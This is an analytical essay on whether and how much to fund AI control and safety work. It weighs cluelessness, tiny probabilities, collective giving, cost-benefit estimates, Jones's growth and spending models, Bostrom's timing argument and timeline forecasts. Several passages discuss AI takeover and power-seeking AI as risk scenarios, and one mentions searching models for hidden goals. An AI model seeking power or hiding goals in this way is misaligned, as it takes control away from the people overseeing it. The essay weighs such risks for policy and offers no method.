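Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty as a range instead of a single number, with the "maximality rule". Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children for about $7,500 each on average. He argues that, on any reasonable estimate, most of the difference between them comes from long-run effects, such as a tiny change in the risk of extinction,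 and nobody knows which charity those effects favor. Someone who cared only about doing the most good therefore needn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

Mogensen also doubts that the rule would oblige anyone to fund work on the long-term dangers of AI, because there is so little evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims. But the rule could still permit funding it. He admits that he can't prove the range of probabilities must be this wide. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but doesn't know how to defend them.

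The maximality rule has its own problems. Suppose the probability that a safety law will pass could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. One bet pays $15 if the law passes and loses $10 if it fails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But each bet alone has an expected value somewhere between −$7.50 and $12.50, so the rule lets a person decline each in turn and miss the $5. Mogensen takes this kind of example from the philosopher Adam Elga, and concludes only that the rule is too plausible to dismiss.

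The range also cannot be too wide. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a range covering everything from 0 to 1 can make learning impossible. Suppose new evidence is 100 times more likely if safety research helps than if it backfires. Someone who had put the probability of backfiring between 20 and 80 per cent should now put it between about 0.25 and 4 per cent. But if their range had included every number between 0 and 1, the evidence would not change it.

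Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides that are hard to weigh, yet most people manage to decide.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reaches a more radical conclusion, which is that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He argues as follows:

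- to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value;
- if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason either way;
- our understanding is that coarse, because we haven't thought of some outcomes and can describe others only vaguely.

"Misaligned AI takes over", for example, could mean a universe of paperclips or a civilisation of happy minds. In DiGiovanni's own model of an AI safety project, the project is good on some reasonable inputs and bad on others. He says this is because we don't know how bad a takeover would be or whether the project would make one less likely.

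Some of what looks like cluelessness about the distant future is ordinary uncertainty about the next ten years. For example, people can investigate whether companies use safety research to release stronger models sooner, and the answer would matter just as much to someone who cared only about people alive now. The value of a galaxy run by AI is harder to study, because nobody will observe it in time to decide about a grant.

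Taken literally, DiGiovanni's conclusion also implies that we have no impartial reason to prevent a nuclear war rather than start one. He would answer that other moral considerations, such as compassion, still rule out starting it. Richard Chappell and Mogensen, whose replies DiGiovanni summarises, think that some actions are so obviously better than others that we should reject any philosophical argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni responds that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, so the feeling of obviousness is weak evidence. That seems right when the consequences span the whole universe over billions of years, but his premises are at least as uncertain as the judgement about nuclear war that they are meant to overturn.

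Greaves and MacAskill have responded to the general worry by saying that they don't think any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni points out that people trying to improve the long-run future have often discovered a consideration that made a seemingly good action look bad. He also suspects that the possibilities we think of are a biased sample, so we can't assume the others cancel out.

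*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats complex cluelessness as a matter of fragile probabilities, which more evidence could easily change. A donor can act on a fragile estimate and still recognise the value of improving it. Suppose a grant is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it does harm, and the donor thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that it helps. Making the grant now has an expected value of 0.1. If a study could settle the question first, the donor would make the grant only if the study showed it would help, which raises the expected value to 0.55. On this view, deep uncertainty is mainly a reason to do more research.

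According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that one option comes out ahead if our intuitions are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that they are, since nobody can check a guess about the total consequences of a grant.

People might instead set aside whatever they are clueless about. Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and two colleagues develop this idea, which they call bracketing, in a 2025 paper summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. In one version, a donor ignores everyone for whom they can't tell which option is better, and decides based on everyone else. Someone choosing between bednets and a wish would ignore distant generations and buy the bednets. The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

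Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future. That could include controlling AI, since a takeover might kill people alive today. But a donor who can't tell whether a grant makes takeover more or less likely would have to set that effect aside too.

### Tarsney's race between growth and decay

Even if a grant clearly makes takeover less likely, later events might cancel its effect before the most valuable part of the future arrives. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models this problem. As Thornley explains, the paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add an expected 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe, and so make a lasting difference.

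Tarsney calls the events that could cancel this difference "exogenous nullifying events". Humanity might survive now only to die out later, or a new civilisation might arise even if humanity died out. In the case of AI, people might lose control later even though a grant prevented an earlier takeover, or regain it after a takeover that the grant failed to prevent. In a simple form, the model is

EV = p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

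Here p is how much the money raises the probability of the better state, and V(t) is how much better that state is in year t. The annual rate of cancelling events is r, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by year t. The integral sums over all future years.

In one version of the model, the value V(t) stays constant. In the other, civilisation spreads through space, so V(t) grows roughly with the cube of time.

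The table uses invented inputs to show how much this matters. It assumes that $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in 10 trillion (10⁻¹³), and that survival is worth 10 billion years of healthy life each year. With growth, settlement adds an equal amount of value by year 1,000 and a thousand times that amount by year 10,000.

| Annual chance of a cancelling event | Expected years of healthy life, constant value | Expected years of healthy life, growing value |
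|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 600 million |

If cancelling events are ten times rarer, the result is ten times larger when value is constant, but about 10,000 times larger when value grows with the cube of time. To match the 10,000 years from public health, the annual chance of a cancelling event must be below about one in 10 million with constant value, or one in 6,400 with growth. With his own inputs, Tarsney finds thresholds of a little over one in 100 million and a little over one in 10,000, respectively. He adopts the total view, which favors longtermism, but chooses empirical assumptions that count against longtermism.

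He concludes that longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that cancelling events happen once in 1,000 years, and gives a 0.1 per cent chance that they happen once in 100,000 years. If value grows over time, the research is worth about 600,000 years of healthy life, 60 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that comes from the one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe and cancelling events turn out to be rare.

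Similarly, in Thorstad's models, a small chance that later risk is very low can dominate the average. Whether that is a good reason to act depends on how people should treat such small chances.

### The dilemma about tiny probabilities

Fanaticism, in the philosophical sense, is the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some payoff large enough to make the gamble better. Maximising expected value has this consequence if value has no upper limit. For example, Mogensen reports Bostrom's calculation that lowering extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ human lives. (A 1 per cent chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would actually make it 10³⁰.)

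Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why this is hard to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you are about to die and have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for one that gives a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade that multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you could win 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die without getting any extra time.

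Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must accept one of three unattractive claims:

- it can be right to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous, which they call recklessness;
- at some point it can be right to refuse a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity;
- A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

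A ceiling on value leads to timidity, because near the ceiling even a tenfold increase in happy years adds so little that a tiny extra risk outweighs it. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, partly because someone who rejects it may have to base a choice on events the choice can't affect. For example, if a ceiling applies to the total value in all of history, whether a gamble is worth taking could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

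Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a similar rule with a far lower threshold. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, since a chance just above it can decide a choice while one just below it is ignored.

The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 10 per cent chance of AI takeover is well above Buffon's threshold. But if takeover could happen at any of a million equally likely moments, the chance of it happening at any particular one is only one in 10 million. A rule that ignored each of these possibilities would ignore takeover altogether. One could instead rank outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the most extreme ones, up to a fixed total probability. This avoids the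 problem with descriptions, but the cut-off is still arbitrary, and the rule would ignore any catastrophe rarer than the cut-off, however bad.

### One donor and a whole society

Ignoring improbable outcomes wouldn't necessarily mean ignoring a small reduction in AI risk. If a donation lowers the chance of takeover from 10 per cent to 9.9999997 per cent, takeover is likely enough to count with or without the donation. Only the donor's chance of preventing it is tiny. People who call such donations fanatical usually have that chance in mind, but a rule that ignores it has strange results when many people act together.

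Suppose 10 million people each give £10,000 to a programme that would lower the chance of takeover from 10 to 7 per cent. Suppose also that each donation contributes equally to the reduction, and that a takeover would kill all eight billion people now alive. The last column excludes any chance of making a difference that is below one in a million.

| Who decides | Reduction in takeover risk | Expected lives saved | Expected lives saved, ignoring tiny chances |
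|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One donor | 3 in a billion | 24 | 0 |
| 100,000 donors acting together | 0.03 percentage points | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| All 10 million donors | 3 percentage points | 240 million | 240 million |

If each donor followed the rule separately, nobody would give, and the group would lose a programme that every donor considered worthwhile for the group. Maximising expected value avoids this problem because the expected values of the individual contributions add up to the group's. People already accept this reasoning about voting. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, but voters can reasonably care about the small chance that theirs will.

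The donor's case is weaker on a more cautious estimate from Greaves and colleagues, who suppose that £1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. A £10,000 donation then lowers it by one in 10 billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive and we count nobody else, that saves 0.8 lives on average, while the best health charities save about four for the same money. If we count 10¹⁴ expected future people, the donation is worth 10,000 lives. On this estimate, the donor's preference for AI work depends on counting people in the distant future, whereas in the table it doesn't.

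Acting together doesn't solve the problem of tiny probabilities if the payoff itself is improbable. Suppose nearly all the expected value comes from a one-in-a-trillion chance that digital minds will one day fill the galaxy. Even if society lowered takeover risk by three percentage points, that would raise the chance of the payoff by only three in 100 trillion. This case for control can fairly be called fanatical. That criticism is much less convincing against a case that counts only people alive now, or a future on Earth that has a reasonable chance of happening.

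A society can also do more than a single donor about effects it can't predict. A donor can't stop a company from using safety research to release a stronger model sooner, but a government that funds the research can also limit how fast companies release models. If those limits removed all the risk from faster development, the totals in the earlier table of estimates would change from 6, 1 and −4 to 6, 3 and 0. The grant would then be better than doing nothing on two estimates and no worse on the third. The limits might also cause harm, for instance if development moved to a country without them.

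## Should control of AI come before other priorities?

Even if work on controlling AI does good, the same money might do more good elsewhere. A charity that hands out bednets against malaria saves a life for about $4,000. A donor with $4 million could therefore save about 1,000 people or fund AI safety research instead. To compare the two, the donor needs to know how much risk the research removes for each dollar, as well as how large the future could be.

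### What $100 of safety research buys

Greaves and MacAskill estimate this from three inputs:

- the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, which they put at 0.1 per cent or more, although experts tend to say 1 to 10 per cent;
- the share of those catastrophes that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent, which they put at 1 per cent or more;
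- the expected number of future lives, for which they use 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴.

The first two inputs imply that $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, the same reduction Greaves and colleagues assume for £1 billion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the lowest of their three population estimates, a $100 donation to the research is therefore worth 100 lives. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives, so the research does 4,000 times as much good.

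The table shows the average number of lives saved per $100 for different inputs. An added column counts only the eight billion people alive now.

| Cut in risk from $1 billion | People alive now | 10¹⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in 100,000 (their estimate) | 0.008 | 100 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00008 | 1 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
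| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000008 | 0.01 | 100 | 10⁸ |

A tenfold change in either the number of future lives or the risk reduction changes the result tenfold. The number of lives affects the size of the result more, because estimates of it differ by a factor of ten billion. But at 10¹⁴ lives, research already beats bednets unless $1 billion removes less than 2.5 billionths of risk, so a larger number hardly affects the decision. For someone who counts only people alive now, the decision depends entirely on the risk reduction. Bednets are about three times as good as research on Greaves and MacAskill's figure, but research is about three times as good as bednets if the risk from AI is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

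The figures in the 10¹⁴ column also depend on humanity being fairly safe later. If every century carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, as in Thorstad's model, surviving this one would be worth only five centuries of life, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. The $100 would then save 0.05 lives, only twice as many as bednets would.

The share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent is the figure with the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. If safety research speeds up dangerous development, the true figure could be negative, and the donation would then do more harm the larger the future is.

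The value of further spending on a cause also depends on how much others have already spent. NASA's survey of large asteroids had cost $71 million by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 of it was worth 500 million lives, using their main estimate of the future population. Finding the remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would cost up to $1.2 billion more, and each $100 would be worth about 300,000 lives, less than a thousandth as much. They made their AI estimate in 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

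Donors who are unsure what works have options other than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research into which projects are effective, or saving the money in a fund until a better opportunity arises. The fund would earn interest, but a later government might misuse it, and the money would be useless if it arrived after a takeover.

### A case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending on AI safety without counting distant generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics), they put an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade at about 1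 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, and claim that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If people will pay $700 each to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, and the calculation runs as follows:

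- a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points;
- across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average;
- at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion;
- if the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package would pass the test even without counting the next generation. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefit is over 20 times the cost with that cut, a 3 per cent discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life.

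The case for the package depends mainly on whether it would work. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a vast set of imagined worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000, which they call a low bar. On the cautious assumptions, it would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one in 1,600. Nobody can check either number.

Of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI work would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe that decade by about one in 65,000. Someone who doubts the package as a whole could still find a reduction of that size plausible.

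Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists ask governments for too much. If the loss of future generations outweighed almost everything else, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies. Voters would reject this, so they want longtermists to campaign only for policies that cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever else citizens would pay for out of concern for the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

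They expect such a policy to lower existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures come first and later ones overlap with them. For example, suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either number removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

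A longtermist might not find "almost as much" reassuring. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, leaving even 0.01 percentage points of avoidable risk means ten billion fewer lives on average. Shulman and Thornley answer that a policy no democracy will keep reduces no risk. They also think longtermists should, on moral grounds, respect what their fellow citizens want.

### How much risk is growth worth?

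Cost-benefit analysis can also favour taking risks, because AI might make people much richer and healthier. The economist Chad Jones, whose work Barnett cites, models this choice. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by g, but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

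v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at level c. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is around 6. One more year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v(c), and the rule stops when the two are equal.

With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with a 33 per cent chance that everyone dies. If welfare instead has an upper limit that people approach fairly quickly, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, with about a 4 per cent chance that everyone dies. When δ is 2 per cent, the target is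 5, which v has already passed, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, the danger is a single gamble and AI can extend lives. Society accepts the gamble if the chance of surviving, multiplied by welfare with AI, exceeds welfare without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and welfare has an upper limit when γ is above 1.

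| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extinction risk, because people who are already comfortable can gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify far more risk, since a year of life gained is comparable with a year lost to extinction.

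Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk from AI that is worth accepting. When Jones lowers the discount rate with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't extend lives, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if it does. It rises in the second case because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare values that enormously.

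The 91 per cent figure assumes that without AI the death rate would never fall. If ordinary medicine would halve it a century later, AI's benefit would last only a century, while extinction would be permanent. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, similarly finds that economic growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Jones also leaves out spending on safety and notes that it might be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower.

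### How much should a country spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The best share of national income, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of American consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

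Jones's fuller model, which does not count future generations, assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varying inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

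The 15.8 per cent figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. With output of $85,000 per person, spending that share of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Jones values a life ten years from now at about $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth only about $25,000 per person.

The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Correcting this is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. The best amount to spend would then be 15.8 per cent at a starting risk of 10 per cent, and zero at a starting risk of 1 per cent. Spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 per cent.

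The simpler formula needs the same correction, which reduces its result from 1.8 per cent of GDP a year to 0.18 per cent. That is still about $50 billion a year for the United States, while Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million. So Jones may well be right that society spends too little, even if his largest figures are wrong. According to Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give the exact number.

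Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far spending can lower the risk. The first $1 billion lowers it by about one in 8 million in Jones's standard case, one in 400,000 at the average rate for Shulman and Thornley's package, and one in 100,000 in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Jones's figure is lower partly because he considers spending trillions of dollars, whereas a small field may still have cheap, effective projects to fund.

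### What caution costs

Controlling AI might require building it more slowly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers existential risk. If the future lasts a billion years at a steady level of value, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different result by considering only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

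(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent, although the threshold would be much lower if AI extended lives by only a few decades.

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom models waiting while safety improves. In his model, launching as soon as possible is usually best if the initial risk is low, and a delay of a few years is typically best if it is higher. Waiting is most useful when safety improves at a moderate pace, because fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. Giving less weight to later years of life usually favours a longer delay, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours a shorter one. Bostrom suggests that it would often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

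The two results differ because they count different losses. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. If the future would last a million years, the delay loses a hundred-thousandth of it and saves a tenth. But people who die during those ten years lose their chance of a 1,400-year life. If 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 years left, 78 per cent survive the delay. Someone alive at the start of the delay then has a 0.78 × 0.9, or 70 per cent, chance of benefiting from AI, compared with 80 per cent without the delay.

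Even on the person-affecting view, whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends on the death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, which is less than 1 per cent of the population a year. At that rate, about 92 per cent of people alive today would survive a ten-year delay, and a person alive today would have an 83 per cent chance of benefiting from AI after it. The death rate among these people will rise as they age, but in the first decade the delay would be worth it.

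Other critics object to the approach itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a technically correct calculation with "close to zero relevance for policy", and expected people to quote it as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström says in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom mostly favours speed, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes in his introduction to the LessWrong version that he had also planned to analyse timing from the viewpoint of existential risk, but left this out because of length.

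People also care about more than how long they will live. Bostrom agrees with critics that many people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. A parent of two might refuse a gamble that raised their own life expectancy if it put both children at risk, even if the children's life expectancy rose too. A small chance of a very long life can also raise life expectancy even when death is almost certain. If launching AI carried a 96 per cent risk of death, it would still raise life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, but only because of the 4 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year of life, which makes such a gamble less attractive.

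### Preparing for 2027 or 2035

How soon AI arrives also affects which work to fund. Forethought compares futures in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimates how good each would be if people avoid AI takeover. Its two authors made separate estimates of the chance of reaching a near-best future:

| AI research fully automated by | First author | Second author |
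|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, the future without takeover is about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than by 2027. The authors expect faster progress in the 2027 case, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They think that by 2045 China would be more likely to lead, and authoritarian governments would control more of the future.

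Because of this difference, work on the 2027 case would have to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could plausibly achieve this larger cut, because fewer other people would be working on the problem. Donors probably do more good by preparing for 2035, since new organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well.

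The likelihood of each case matters too. Suppose the researcher could cut the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case and one in the 2035 case. On the first author's figures, the gains are 0.0042 and 0.0027, so the 2027 case looks better. But if automation by 2035 is twice as likely as automation by 2027, the 2035 case has the larger expected gain.

Work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk is worth more when people are likely to avoid takeover anyway. Forethought expects this to favour later dates, perhaps 2045. It warns that these conclusions are fragile, and that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. It says the main lesson is to consider the value of the future as well as the risk.

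### Rival uses of the money

Global health work has much better evidence behind it than work on controlling AI. Researchers can count how many children die with and without bednets, and a charity that fails can find out and change its methods, but nobody can observe whether a safety grant prevented an AI takeover.

AI safety can pass a government's cost-benefit test without being a better use of money than bednets. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Either price is low for the US government, which values an American life at millions of dollars, but several times the price of saving a life with bednets. A donor who counts everyone alive equally, gives no weight to future people and accepts these figures should buy bednets. The AI part of the package may save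 lives for less than the rest, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate its effect separately.

Preventing other catastrophes competes with AI safety even among longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for $100, using 10¹⁴ future lives, are:

| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---:|
| AI safety | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 |

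Most of the gap between AI and pandemics comes from the assumed costs. Greaves and MacAskill assume that removing 1 per cent of the risk costs $250 billion for pandemics but only $1 billion for AI. The pandemic figure is a very high estimate, and the spending wouldn't be aimed at the worst diseases in particular. The rest comes from the risk estimates. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of extinction from a pandemic this century at about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent, which would raise the 0.02 lives to about 12 even at the $250 billion cost. A project to stop engineered pandemics might therefore do as much good as AI safety.

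The case for preparing for pandemics can also be made without guessing about unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that reducing the yearly chance of another from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States, even if no pandemic ever threatened human survival.

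Whether nuclear war deserves priority over AI depends on how much weight one gives future generations. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5 per cent, half his figure for an AI catastrophe. But he puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of his figure for AI, because survivors would probably recover. Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next few decades could reasonably treat the two as similar priorities, while someone who mainly cares about the long run will usually put AI first, unless they think Ord's estimate for AI is far too high.

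Harms that AI already causes have a claim to priority that cost per life saved doesn't capture. If a faulty system stops a disabled person's benefit payments, officials know who was harmed and can put it right. The government also caused the harm, and many people think a government should stop wronging its citizens before it spends money to prevent uncertain disasters, even if prevention would do more good in total.

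Work on present harms and work on control sometimes need the same tools. A law that lets inspectors examine an AI system and order a company to switch it off could help the person who lost their benefits and help people stop a system that was trying to gain power. In other cases, they compete for time. An engineer who spends a year looking for hidden goals in the most advanced models can't spend that year correcting errors in the benefits system, and a legislature may have time to pass only one AI law.
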